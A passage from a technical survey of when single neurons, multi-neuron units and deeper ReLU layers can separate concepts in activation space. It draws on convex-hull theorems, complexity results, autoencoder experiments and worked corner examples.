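Reading the neuron as "strictly between 0 and 5" separates the concept perfectly. This does not contradict the theorem, because the range corresponds to a strip between two parallel lines, not a half-space. A range also lets a single neuron separate exclusive-or, which is impossible when the neuron is read as on or off. The value of max(0, x₁ + x₂) is between 0.5 and 1.5 if and only if exactly one input is on.

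If (0, 0) joins the non-concept points, no neuron can separate the concept with a single range, because its score at the origin is the average of its scores at two opposite corners and so falls within any range that includes both. Two ranges are enough. The neuron max(0, x + 0.1y + 4) has activations of 2.9, 3.1, 4.9 and 5.1 on the concept and 1, 3.7, 4, 4.3 and 7 on the other points, so "2.5 to 3.5 or 4.5 to 5.5" picks out the concept. Almost any direction gives every point in a finite dataset its own activation, so with enough ranges one neuron can separate any concept. A claim that a neuron represents a concept through its ranges therefore means little without the number of ranges and a test on new data.

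It also matters whether the network itself uses the range. A researcher can read off the range directly, but the network needs further neurons to use it. A later neuron that receives only this activation can respond to values above 5 or to values below 5, but it cannot respond only to values between 0 and 5.

Methods for interpreting image models usually label a neuron by looking only at the top 0.5 percent of its activations, and much of the work on ranges responds to this practice. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found that moving this threshold changes the kinds of label a neuron receives. They divided each neuron's non-zero activations into several ranges and, for each range, searched for a logical formula, such as "(cat and white) or dog", that described where in the pictures it occurred.

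La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, measured how well such formulas fit. They divided the activations of 512 neurons in a scene-recognition network into five ranges and allowed up to three concepts per formula. With hand-outlined concepts, the average intersection over union (1 is a perfect match) fell from 0.219 in the lowest range to 0.070 in the highest. The lower ranges may score higher because they cover more of each picture and so overlap more easily with a broad label, but the match is poor in every range. Using a segmentation model to outline the concepts raised the average for the highest range only to 0.079.

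Some of the mismatch may come from how the formulas are found. The standard method, beam search, builds a formula in steps and keeps only the few best candidates at each one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) compares beam search formulas with the best possible formulas for 50 neurons of an image network. More than 30 percent of the beam search formulas were suboptimal, both for the usual top activations and for a broader range of activations.

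In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of individual neurons in language models on texts from different categories, such as sports news and business news. For each category, a neuron's activations roughly followed a bell curve, often with a different average from the other categories. They therefore assigned each category the range within 2.5 standard deviations of its average. To test the ranges, they set many neurons to zero, either always or only when the activation fell in the target category's range, and measured how far the model's accuracy dropped on the target category and on the others.

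| Model and task | Target, whole neurons | Target, range only | Others, whole neurons | Others, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia categories | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia categories | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

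The figures are drops in accuracy, in percentage points. Zeroing only the range reduced accuracy on the target category about as much as zeroing whole neurons did, and reduced it less on the other categories. It also did less harm to the model's general ability to predict text. In a third model, BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other categories, so the ranges had no advantage on this measure.

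The equal damage to the target is weaker evidence than it seems, because the range contains almost all of a neuron's activations on the target category. On those texts, the two methods therefore set nearly the same neurons to zero. The experiment mainly measures how often activations on other categories fall outside the range, and in Llama they often fall inside it. If two categories have equally wide bell curves, their ranges overlap unless their averages are more than five standard deviations apart. When Haider and colleagues compared pairs of emotions in Llama's neurons, 42 percent of the comparisons showed an overlap of more than 75 percent, and only 4 percent showed one of less than 25 percent. They acknowledge that ranges do not fully separate the concepts in a neuron. Their results suggest that intervening on ranges is more precise than switching off whole neurons, but do not establish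 that the model itself distinguishes concepts by range.

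## Combining several neurons into one unit

The neuron max(0, x + y + 2.5) separates the corner concept when it is read only between 0 and 5, because the upper limit adds a second boundary. Its mirror image, max(0, 2.5 − x − y), provides the same boundary when both neurons are read as on or off. Both are active at the concept points, where x + y is −2, 0 or 2. The original neuron is inactive at (−3, 0) and (0, −3), and its mirror image is inactive at (3, 0) and (0, 3). A unit that is active only when both neurons are active therefore separates the concept, which no single neuron read as on or off can do.

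Zhang and colleagues prove exactly when such a unit exists. C is again a closed and bounded concept, D is the set of non-concept points, and the data as a whole are bounded:

A unit of finitely many neurons can separate C from D if and only if the convex hull of C shares no point with the closure of D.

The condition for a single neuron was stricter because it involved the hull of D, not just D itself. With several neurons, non-concept points may surround the concept, as long as they all stay at least some fixed positive distance from the concept's hull.

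To prove this, suppose first that a unit separates C from D. Each of its neurons is active on all of C and therefore on the whole convex hull of C. If some point p of the hull were also in the closure of D, every neuron's score would be positive at p and, by continuity, within some distance of p. Because there are finitely many neurons, the smallest of these distances works for all of them. But D has points within any distance of p, so the unit would be active at a point of D, which contradicts the assumption that it separates C from D.

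Now suppose that C's hull and the closure of D share no point, and take any y in the closure of D. Let u be the point of the hull closest to y. The boundary halfway between u and y gives a neuron that is active on the whole hull and inactive on an open patch around y. If D is finite, one such neuron for each point of D completes the unit. If D is infinite, finitely many neurons are still enough, because the closure of D is closed and bounded and finitely many of the patches therefore cover it.

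The limit to finitely many neurons matters. In the earlier example, the data are the numbers from 0 to 2 and the concept is the numbers from 0 to 1. The neurons max(0, 1 + 1/k − x), for k = 1, 2, 3, …, together exclude every number above 1, but any finite selection fails to exclude some numbers slightly above 1.

If we add (0, 0) to the non-concept points in the corner example, no number of neurons can separate the concept. The origin is the average of the four corners, so every neuron active at all four corners is also active at the origin.

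Swapping the concept and non-concept points can change whether a unit can separate them. When the corners are the concept, two neurons are enough to separate them from the outer points. When the four outer points are the concept, no unit can separate them from the corners, because their convex hull is the diamond where |x| + |y| is at most 3, which contains all four corners. For the same reason, a unit may exist for "dog" but not for "not a dog".

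On binary inputs, a unit can separate any set of inputs from the rest, because a corner of a cube is never a weighted average of other corners. It can therefore produce exclusive-or and the many other labelings that no single neuron can, but it may need many neurons to do so. Parity, which is true when an odd number of inputs is on, requires a separate neuron for every corner where it is false. Suppose one neuron were inactive at two such corners. Swapping the value of one input on which they differ gives two new corners with an odd number of inputs on, so the neuron must be active at both. But the new pair has the same midpoint as the old one, so the neuron's score there would have to be both positive and not positive, which is impossible. Parity is false at half of all corners, so with ten inputs it takes 512 neurons.

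### Families of concepts

Suppose every data point belongs to at least one of finitely many concepts. Then each concept can have its own unit exactly when, for every two concepts A and B, the hull of A shares no point with the closure of the part of B outside A. Zhang and colleagues derive this corollary by noting that the data points outside A are the union of the parts of the other concepts outside A, and that the closure of a finite union is the union of the closures.

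Testing concepts in pairs is therefore enough for units, though not for single neurons. For example, no single neuron can separate the middle of three clusters on a line from the other two, but a unit with one boundary on each side of that cluster can.

The corollary also applies to nested concepts such as "dog" and "animal". All dogs are animals, so the unit for "animal" doesn't have to exclude them. A unit for "dog" exists only if no other animal lies in the convex hull of the dogs. If a picture of a wolf fell between pictures of two breeds of dog, no unit could include both breeds and exclude the wolf, however many neurons it combined.

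If one neuron can separate each concept A from the part of any other concept outside A, then with k concepts each unit needs at most k − 1 neurons. Ten concepts would need at most 90 neurons in total, and fewer if units shared neurons. Without this stronger condition, the number of concepts does not limit the number of neurons. For example, if a disc of radius 1 lies inside a ring that starts at radius 1.1, a unit for the disc needs 8 neurons, because the polygon they form around the disc has to fit into the gap. If the ring starts at radius 1.01, the unit needs 23.

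### Testing the data point by point

For finite data, a computer can check each non-concept point separately. Fukuda (2004), in *Is there an efficient way of determining whether a given point q...*, advises against computing the whole hull first, because the number of inequalities that describe it is often exponential in the number of dimensions and points. The standard method is a linear program for each point q, whose unknowns are a direction z and a limit z₀:

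maximize z·q − z₀, subject to

- z·c ≤ z₀ for every concept point c
- z·q − z₀ ≤ 1

The maximum is 0 if q lies in the concept's hull and 1 if it does not. If it is 1, the neuron max(0, z₀ + 0.5 − z·x) has a score of at least 0.5 at every concept point and −0.5 at q. If the maximum is 1 for every non-concept point, these neurons together form a separating unit. If it is 0 for any non-concept point q, the solver's multipliers give weights that express q as a weighted average of the concept points, which proves that no separating unit exists.

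By Carathéodory's theorem, such a proof needs at most 769 concept points and one non-concept point in 768 dimensions. In the corner example with the origin added, three points are enough, since (0, 0) is halfway between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). One wrong label can therefore make exact separation impossible, however many neurons the unit combines.

For the point (3, 0) in the original corner example, the program has more than one best solution. A solver may return z = (0.5, 0) and z₀ = 0.5, which gives the same boundary as max(0, 2 − x) and excludes only (3, 0). It may also return z = (1, 1) and z₀ = 2, which gives max(0, 2.5 − x − y) and also excludes (0, 3). The procedure can end with two neurons or four, depending on which solutions the solver returns.

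### Finding the fewest neurons

One neuron per non-concept point is always enough if any unit exists, but the minimum is often much smaller. For points in the plane, Mitchell and Suri (1995) describe an algorithm by Herbert Edelsbrunner and Franco Preparata that finds this minimum by constructing the separating convex polygon with the fewest corners. It takes time proportional to n log n for n points.

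*On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability* (Megiddo, 1988) proves that even deciding whether two neurons are enough is NP-complete when the number of dimensions can vary. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. Such a method would also lead to fast solutions for thousands of other problems that seem equally hard.

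The proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of points. The origin is a concept point, and each true-or-false variable has its own axis with one non-concept point on either side of the origin. A neuron that is active at the origin can't exclude both of these points, because the origin lies between them. So one neuron has to exclude the point on the positive side and the other neuron the point on the negative side. Which neuron excludes which point encodes whether the variable is true. Further concept points encode the conditions of the puzzle, and two neurons are enough exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

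Megiddo also showed that the problem takes only polynomial time if both the number of neurons and the number of dimensions are fixed. In d dimensions, it is enough to try boundaries determined by at most d + 1 data points. In 768 dimensions, there are far too many groups of up to 769 points to try. *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (2009) proves a hardness result for two neurons. Under a standard assumption, this result implies that the power of n in the running time of any exact method has to grow with the dimension.

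Guo (2026) proved in *NP-Completeness of the Three-Dimensional Polyhedral Separation Problem* that finding the fewest neurons can be hard even in three dimensions. The motivation was bone surgery, where a surgeon wants to enclose a whole tumour with a few flat cuts and spare as much healthy bone as possible. Guo starts from the problem of choosing the fewest vertices of a polyhedron so that every edge has a chosen vertex on at least one end, which was already known to be hard. Each vertex corresponds to a possible cut and each edge to a point of healthy bone. A cut spares a point exactly when its vertex is an end of that point's edge.

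Even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. Suppose the smallest suitable unit has t neurons and there are p non-concept points. *Learning convex polytopes with margin* (Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues, 2018) proves that it is NP-hard to find a unit with fewer than t × p^(1−o(1)) neurons, where the exponent approaches 1 from below as p grows. The trivial unit, with one neuron per non-concept point, is at most p times as large as the smallest one, so no known fast method can guarantee a much better ratio. This result applies to the worst case, and data with clear gaps are easier.

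A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the neuron that covers the concept and excludes the most remaining non-concept points. If t neurons are enough to exclude all the non-concept points, then at each step at least one of them excludes at least 1/t of the remaining points, so at most a fraction 1 − 1/t is left. With t = 5 and 10,000 non-concept points, 42 steps are enough, because 10,000 × 0.8⁴² is less than 1.

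The hard part is finding the best neuron at each step. The directional measure of Wei and colleagues depends on the same neuron, and Gottlieb and colleagues prove that finding even a rough substitute for it is NP-hard in general. If every boundary of the best unit is at least γ away from the data, they can guarantee a unit of about t log n neurons for n points. But the running time is n to a power that grows faster than 1/γ², which is impractical when γ is small.

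Gottlieb and colleagues also tested a simpler version that tries 10,000 random directions at each step and keeps the best. Each target region was the intersection of d half-spaces in d dimensions, with d ranging from 2 to 20. At worst, in 11 dimensions, the method used about three times as many half-spaces as the target. The results improved in higher dimensions, but they attribute this to the test, because random boundaries in those dimensions cut off less of the ball that contained the data and left fewer points to exclude.

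A claim that a concept takes seven neurons therefore usually means that someone found a unit of seven, and a smaller one may exist.

### Approximating a region

Approximation also counts errors in places with no data. Zhang and colleagues prove that units can make the approximation error as small as desired if and only if the concept C differs from some convex set K only on a set of zero weight. In symbols, ν(C Δ K) = 0, where ν is again the weighting of the surrounding space.

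If such a K exists, units can fit it ever more closely by using more boundaries. Conversely, suppose there are units with errors below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These errors have a finite sum, so only a set of points with zero weight is misclassified by infinitely many of the units. Let K be the set of points that activate all the units from some stage onwards. Then K differs from C only by a set of zero weight. K is also convex, because if two points activate all the units from some stage onwards, so does every point between them.

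If ν gives all its weight to a finite set of data points, the condition is the same as for separation: no non-concept point may lie in the concept's convex hull.

For a concept C that is not convex, some error remains however many neurons the unit has. This irreducible error is the lowest value of ν(C Δ K) that convex sets K can reach or approach. A unit with the lowest possible error may leave out a small part of the concept instead of covering the concept's whole convex hull. Suppose the concept consists of the numbers from 0 to 4 and from 9 to 10, and ν is uniform from 0 to 10. The hull includes everything from 0 to 10, so its error is 50 percent. The interval from 0 to 4 misses the smaller piece, but its error is only 10 percent.

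### How the number of neurons grows with dimension

A disc is convex, but its edge is curved, so a unit made of finitely many neurons can only approximate it. A regular polygon with m sides, each touching a disc of radius 1 from outside, has area m tan(π/m), while the disc has area π. The excess area is 27 percent for 4 sides, 5.5 percent for 8 and 1.3 percent for 16, so doubling the number of sides cuts the excess to roughly a quarter.

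Zhang and colleagues extend this to r dimensions, using a theorem by Monika Ludwig. Let K be a convex region with a smooth boundary that curves everywhere, and let ν have a continuous, positive density. For every large enough m, some unit of at most m neurons has an error of at most

ν(C Δ K) + A·m^(−2/(r−1))

where the constant A depends on K, ν and r but not on m. The first term is the error of K itself, which is zero if the concept is K.

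The exponent depends on the dimension of the boundary, which is r − 1. If m flat pieces cover the boundary evenly, the angle θ between the directions that neighbouring pieces face is proportional to m^(−1/(r−1)). The gap between a sphere and a flat piece touching it is proportional to θ² at the piece's edge, so the error is proportional to m^(−2/(r−1)).

Halving this error requires about 2^((r−1)/2) times as many neurons, where r is the dimension of the flat subspace that contains the concept. The factor is 1.4 for r = 2, 2 for r = 3 and 256 for r = 17. This dimension may be much smaller than the number of neurons in the layer, but the rate then holds only if ν also puts all its weight on that subspace, so inputs outside it don't contribute to the error.

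A formula in Gorodzha, Hoehner and Kur (2026), in *Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes*, gives lower limits on the number of flat boundaries. For a ball and an error of 10 percent of its volume, they are:

| Dimensions | Neurons needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 620 |
| 20 | about 225,000 |
| 50 | about 5.8 trillion |

Exponential growth in the number of boundaries is enough as well as necessary, as Kur (2017) showed in *Approximation of the Euclidean ball by polytopes with a restricted number of facets* by intersecting random slabs. If the number grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension, the error tends to 100 percent of the ball's volume, which is the error of a unit that is never active.

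These numbers depend on the region's shape and on how the error is weighted. A cube in 768 dimensions needs only 1,536 neurons, one for each flat side. *Gaussian Approximation of Convex Sets by Intersections of Halfspaces* (De, Nadimpalli and Servedio, 2023) weights the error by a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, instead of measuring it by volume. For a ball in n dimensions that contains half the total weight, the number of half-spaces needed for a fixed accuracy grows as 2 to a power proportional to √n. Quadrupling the dimension therefore squares the number, while exponential growth would raise it to the fourth power. Separating a finite dataset can take far fewer neurons, because the boundaries can pass anywhere through the gaps between the points.

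Zhang and colleagues checked the rate on artificial concepts in 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. They rescaled each concept to roughly a ball, chose up to 1,024 directions spread evenly around it, and placed a boundary in each direction at the distance that gave the fewest errors. The error fell at the predicted rate or faster, and more slowly in higher dimensions. They fitted the constant A to the results, so this tests only the shape of the curve. The error of units from trained sparse autoencoders also fell quickly at first, then levelled off.

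### Units in trained autoencoders

The theorems establish which neurons could exist, but not whether training produces them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on points in the plane that formed eight separate clusters of 10,000, and treated each cluster as a concept. Some autoencoders used ReLU, and others used Top-K, which keeps only the k highest scores for each input, so its activation regions need not be half-spaces. To build a unit, they ranked an autoencoder's neurons by their individual F1 scores and combined the top few, trying different numbers. They reported the best result from ten random seeds, so the figures show what training can achieve rather than its typical result.

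| Concept | Autoencoder | F1, one neuron | F1, best unit | Neurons in the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the edge of the data | ReLU | 0.475 | 0.996 | 3 |
| Surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.405 | 0.887 | 7 |
| Surrounded by others | Top-K | 0.441 | 0.958 | 3 |

A neuron active on exactly four of the eight clusters, including the right one, would have an F1 of 0.4. The best single ReLU neuron for the surrounded concept has about the same F1, and the other six neurons in the unit remove most of the wrongly included points.

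One neuron can separate the concept at the edge of the data, so this concept does not need a unit of several neurons. In some of the autoencoders, a single neuron did reach an F1 of 1. In the autoencoder shown in the table, no neuron had a boundary in the right place, but three poorly placed boundaries together did almost as well. A concept may therefore take several neurons in a trained autoencoder because the autoencoder lacks a suitable neuron, rather than because of the concept's shape. The linear program for a single neuron can distinguish the two cases because it depends only on the data.

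Ranking neurons by their individual scores may also have kept the scores of the combinations low. Two high-scoring neurons can have nearly the same boundary, so the second adds little. A low-scoring neuron may be the only one that excludes a particular neighbour, but it comes near the end of the ranking.

In a second dataset, the clusters partly overlapped, and the units also had to exclude the empty space between them. For a concept that overlapped one other concept, the F1 of the ReLU units rose from 0.710 with one neuron to 0.928 with four. For a concept that overlapped three others, it rose from 0.283 with one neuron to only 0.626 with five.

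A neuron that is hard to interpret by itself can be essential to a unit. In the corner example, suppose the four corners are pictures of dogs, and the outer points (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, 0) and (0, −3) are a car, a tree, a boat and a lamp. The neuron max(0, 2.5 + x + y) is active for dogs, the car and the tree, and max(0, 2.5 − x − y) is active for dogs, the boat and the lamp. Both are polysemantic, each with an F1 of only 0.8 for dogs, but only dogs activate both. Discarding either neuron because it had no clear meaning would remove the boundary that excludes two of the other objects.

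## Adding layers for concepts that are not convex

When (0, 0) is one of the non-concept points, no unit, however many neurons it has, can separate the corner concept from them. A neuron in a later layer can, because its inputs are the activations of earlier neurons and it can activate without all of them being active.

### Which logical operations keep a region convex

A unit combines neurons by "and", which always gives a convex region because each neuron's half-space is convex. Using "and not" with a single neuron keeps the region convex, since the points where a neuron is inactive form a half-space too.

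Joining convex concepts with "or" can produce a concept that is not convex. For example, two separate discs are each convex, but a point midway between them belongs to neither. Using "and not" to exclude a conjunction can have the same effect, because "not (P and Q)" means "not P or not Q".

If the animals fill a convex region, the category "animals other than dogs" is also convex when one neuron can separate the dogs from the other animals. If the dogs lie in the middle, it takes several neurons to enclose them, and removing them leaves a hole. A dog may then lie between a wolf and a fox, and any neuron that includes the wolf and the fox also includes the dog.

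One hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) can represent such a region. Suppose m threshold neurons enclose the animals and k enclose the dogs, and each outputs 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The output neuron has weight k for each animal neuron, weight −1 for each dog neuron, and bias −k(m − 1). A dog activates all the neurons, so the score is 0. Any other animal leaves at least one dog neuron inactive, so the score is at least 1. A non-animal leaves at least one animal neuron inactive, so the score is at most 0. Shonkwiler proves that one hidden layer of threshold neurons can represent any convex polytope (a convex region with flat faces) with another removed from its interior, and any region formed by repeated deletions of this kind.

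*Defining Neural Network Architecture through Polytope Structures of Dataset* (Lee, Mammadov and Ye, 2024) gives a version for ReLU networks with two hidden layers. Each first-layer neuron provides one face of a polytope, each second-layer neuron represents one polytope, and the output neuron adds some polytopes and subtracts others. A hexagon with a pentagonal hole takes eleven neurons in the first layer and two in the second. When Lee, Mammadov and Ye trained a network of this size on that shape, the eleven first-layer boundaries settled along its eleven sides.

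They also searched for polytopes around classes of images, working directly with pixel values and requiring 99.99 percent accuracy. For each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset, one polytope with four to eight faces was enough. For T-shirts in a dataset of clothing pictures, they found no suitable polytope with fewer than 30 faces, because every candidate also contained many similar-looking clothes. The difference of two polytopes, with nine and three faces, worked. A failed search doesn't prove that no single polytope exists, but testing each non-concept picture with the linear program for units would show whether one does.

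### Solving the corner example

Six ReLU neurons and an output neuron can separate the corners from the outer points and the origin. The first hidden layer consists of max(0, x + y), max(0, −x − y), max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). Each opposite pair adds up to an absolute value, so the four activations add up to

s = |x + y| + |x − y|

The second hidden layer has two units, max(0, s − 2) and max(0, 2 − s), which add up to |s − 2|. The output neuron then computes the score 1.5 − |s − 2|.

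| Points | First-layer activations | s | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | (2, 0, 0, 0) at (1, 1) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Outer points | (3, 0, 3, 0) at (3, 0) | 6 | −2.5 |
| Origin | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |

The score is positive only at the corners. Over the whole plane, it is positive on a square ring with outer sides of 3.5 and inner sides of 0.5.

The earlier tests explain why this takes two steps. In the four-dimensional activation space of the first hidden layer, s is 2 at every corner and therefore throughout the corners' hull. The origin, where s is 0, is no longer in the hull, so a unit can now separate the concept. A single neuron still can't, because the average of the corners, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), also lies in the hull of the non-concept points. After the second hidden layer, one neuron is enough. An, Boussaid and colleagues prove in *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier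 Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (2017) that two hidden layers can always make two disjoint finite sets separable by a single neuron.

### The convex-cover theorem

For sets that may be infinite, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, give an exact condition. They require separation with a margin, which means that the network's output is at least some fixed m > 0 on one set and at most −m on the other. Their theorem is:

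A finite ReLU network can separate two non-empty sets with a margin if and only if each set can be covered by finitely many closed convex sets, with every set in one cover at a positive distance from every set in the other. In that case, two hidden layers are enough.

Suppose first that a network separates the sets. It has finitely many neurons, so it has finitely many patterns of active and inactive neurons. The inputs with a given pattern form a convex region on which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Within each region, the points with an output of at least m/2 therefore form a convex piece, and these pieces cover the first set. The pieces with an output of at most −m/2 cover the second set. The output of a finite ReLU network changes by at most some fixed amount L per unit of distance, so opposite pieces are at least m/L apart. (Adding the pieces' edges makes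 them closed without changing these bounds.)

Now suppose that convex pieces P₁, P₂, … cover the concept and Q₁, Q₂, … cover the other set. Let δ be the smallest distance between opposite pieces. For each pair, the separation theorem gives a first-layer neuron with activation zᵢⱼ that is inactive on Pᵢ and has an activation of at least δ/4 on Qⱼ. The second layer has one neuron for each concept piece:

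qᵢ = max(0, δ/4 − zᵢ₁ − zᵢ₂ − …)

On Pᵢ, every activation subtracted in qᵢ is zero, so qᵢ is δ/4. A point of the other set lies in some Qⱼ, where zᵢⱼ is at least δ/4 for every i, so every qᵢ is zero. The output q₁ + q₂ + … − δ/8 is therefore at least δ/8 on the concept and exactly −δ/8 on the other set.

Two hidden layers are always enough because each second-layer neuron performs an "and" that picks out one convex piece, and the output neuron joins the pieces by "or". With M concept pieces and N non-concept pieces, the construction uses MN neurons in the first hidden layer and M in the second. In the corner example, the two right-hand corners can form one concept piece and the two left-hand corners another. The non-concept points need three pieces: (3, 0), (−3, 0) and the vertical segment through the origin. The first hidden layer therefore has six neurons and the second has two.

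However, rebuilding a deep network in this way could take a piece for every activation pattern, and the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The theorem guarantees that a network with two hidden layers exists, but not that it is small enough to be practical.

Some sets have no suitable covers even though they are a positive distance apart. For example, every even integer is at least 1 away from every odd integer. But if finitely many convex sets cover the even integers, one of them contains two even integers and therefore an odd one between them. So no finite ReLU network can separate all even integers from all odd ones with a margin.

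### When one hidden layer is enough

For bounded sets, the cover condition means that the sets are a positive distance apart. Liu and Yang note that one hidden layer is then enough, and credit the result to Ghosal and colleagues. Any finite dataset meets the condition if no concept point coincides with a non-concept point. For finite data, the open questions are how large the network must be and how it will classify new inputs.

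Even one hidden layer can save many neurons. A unit for parity with ten inputs needs 512 neurons because it can only combine them by "and". If t inputs are on, the sum

t − 2 max(0, t − 1) + 2 max(0, t − 2) − … − 2 max(0, t − 9)

is 1 when t is odd and 0 when it is even. Ten ReLU neurons, each connected to all ten inputs, and an output neuron can compute this.

One hidden layer may be unable to separate unbounded sets that two hidden layers can separate. Liu and Yang take the points in three-dimensional space whose coordinates are all at least 1 in absolute value, which form eight regions, one for each combination of signs. A region belongs to the concept if the product of its three signs is positive. The distance between the two classes is 2, and each class consists of four convex regions, so two hidden layers are enough.

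Suppose that a network with one hidden layer separated them. Far from the origin, its output along any ray would change at a constant rate. Because max(0, v) equals (v + |v|)/2, this rate is the sum of a linear part and a symmetric part, which is the same in opposite directions. Opposite octants have opposite labels, so in every octant the linear part must have the sign that matches the label and be at least as large in magnitude as the symmetric part. But octants with both labels meet along each axis, so the linear part must be zero there and hence everywhere. The symmetric part is no larger, so it is zero too.

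The output therefore levels off along almost every ray. Far from the origin, crossing the plane x = 0 changes this level by an amount that doesn't depend on y or z, because the change comes only from neurons with boundaries parallel to that plane. To match the labels, the output would have to rise where y and z have the same sign and fall where their signs differ, which is impossible if the change is the same everywhere. If we cut the regions off at any finite distance, the classes become bounded and one hidden layer is enough again.

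### How an activation function separates classes

A ReLU can send many different points to zero. In the corner example without the origin, max(0, x + y − 2.5) and max(0, −x − y − 2.5) are both inactive on the whole concept, so they send all four corners to (0, 0). They send each outer point to (0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5). A neuron in the next layer that subtracts both activations from 0.25 separates the concept. The same construction, which An and colleagues use in their proof, turns any separating unit for finite data into a single neuron one layer later.

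It also erases all differences between the concept points. *How Can Deep Rectifier Networks Achieve Linear Separability and Preserve Distances?* (An, Boussaid and Bennamoun, 2015) shows how hidden layers can make classes separable while roughly preserving distances, so that a wide margin in the last layer corresponds to a wide margin in the original data. Wei and colleagues point out that this construction uses pairs such as max(0, g) and max(0, −g). Subtracting the second from the first recovers g, so the pair loses no information.

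A badly chosen layer can remove distinctions that later layers cannot recover. If the first layer consists of max(0, x) and max(0, y), it maps the corner (−1, −1) and the non-concept points (0, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, −3) all to (0, 0). Every later layer then gives the same output for all four points.

Wei and colleagues give a condition under which an activation function is certain to help. They start from the best half-space that contains the concept, which admits some non-concept examples (intruders) and excludes the rest. They bound how far the activation function can move each example in the direction that leads out of the half-space. If these bounds guarantee that every excluded example ends up farther out than the whole concept, a new boundary can still exclude them all. The same boundary can also exclude any intruder that is guaranteed to end up farther out than the whole concept. If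 the concept has n examples and r intruders are excluded this way, the directional measure s, which is 1 minus the number of intruders per concept example, rises by at least r/n.

They also show how to choose weights that meet the condition when some intruders lie close to a flat surface and the concept points lie farther from it. In the corner example with the origin, s starts at 0.25, with three intruders. Consider a layer with three neurons:

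a₁ = max(0, x), a₂ = max(0, −x), a₃ = max(0, −x − y − 2)

and a neuron in the next layer with the score a₁ + a₂ − 3a₃ − 0.5. Before the activation function, x and −x cancel. Afterwards they add up to |x|, which is 1 at every corner but 0 at (0, 0) and (0, 3), so the score excludes those two intruders. The third neuron keeps (−3, 0) and (0, −3) excluded. Only (3, 0) still gets in, and s rises to 0.75. Adding a fourth neuron, max(0, x − 2), with the weight −3 excludes that point too, so four neurons in one hidden layer solve the whole example.

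To test the guarantee, Wei and colleagues generated data with s = 0.6 and applied ReLU and two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU, with many scales and shifts. The condition for preserving exclusions held in 8,202 of 18,360 trials, and in all of these the gain was at least the guaranteed amount. In one setting, the guaranteed gain for GELU and SiLU averaged 0.3725 and the actual gain averaged 0.375. In another 600 trials, they built layers for data that satisfied the surface condition, and s reached 1 every time. These results match the theory, but the data were artificial, and trained networks may not meet the conditions.

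### Layers with random weights

Hidden layers can make classes separable without being trained. Liu and Yang consider two ReLU layers with random weights and biases, followed by one output neuron whose weights are chosen afterwards. Each class must consist of finitely many closed convex pieces, with a positive distance between any two pieces from different classes. If the pieces also meet a condition on their directions, wide enough random layers make the classes separable with probability as close to 1 as desired.

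For two opposite pieces, the vectors from points of one to points of the other, their positive multiples, and all limits of these form a cone. The condition is that this cone must be pointed, meaning that it never contains both a non-zero vector and its opposite. Bounded pieces at a positive distance always satisfy this, because there is a direction in which every point of one lies at least a fixed positive distance beyond every point of the other.

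Random layers may fail to separate the classes when the pieces are unbounded. Suppose three horizontal strips extend forever to the right, with the concept at heights from 1 to 2 and from −2 to −1, and the other class at heights from −0.5 to 0.5. Two neurons can separate the classes by computing |y|, but random layers fail with probability 1, however many there are and however wide. Far enough to the right, every random neuron stays either active or inactive across all three strips, so the network acts as an affine map there. For large t, the points (t, 1) and (t, −1) belong to the concept and (t, 0) does not, but the network sends (t, 0) to the midpoint between the images of the other two, so no output neuron can separate the classes.

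The layer width that guarantees success depends on how widely the cone's directions spread, not just on the number of dimensions. Liu and Yang measure this spread by the Gaussian width, which is how far a set extends, on average, in a random direction. They tested four disc-shaped pieces arranged in an exclusive-or pattern and looked for the smallest pair of layers that succeeded in at least 95 percent of trials. When the squared Gaussian width rose from 0.05 to 3, the layers grew from 8 and 12 neurons to 56 and 256. When they kept the squared width near 0.5 and raised the cone's dimension from 32 to 512, layers of 16 and 24 neurons were enough throughout.

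Wei and colleagues found a similar effect in a vision transformer, a standard network that starts with random weights. They counted how many of the 200 image classes a single neuron could separate from all the others, before and after each block's GELU activation function.

| Network | Block | Before activation | After activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | first | 0 | 65.4 |
| Untrained | second | 8 | 99.4 |
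| Trained | first | 7 | 177 |
| Trained | second | 173 | 177 |

The figures are averages over five searches for suitable boundaries and, as before, they are lower limits. Even so, the activation function coincides with a large increase in the untrained network, which has learned nothing about the classes.

### What a deep neuron picks out in input space

A deep neuron is limited to a half-space only in the previous layer's activation space. In the network's original input space, the region where it activates can be a union of many polytopes. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes how activation patterns divide the input space into such polytopes.

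*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* also notes that each polytope is the solution set of finitely many linear inequalities. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) explains why for networks without biases. For a fixed activation pattern of the earlier neurons, a neuron's score is a linear function of the input. Biases only add a constant, so the same argument applies to networks that have them. Each pattern therefore contributes at most one convex piece to the neuron's region.

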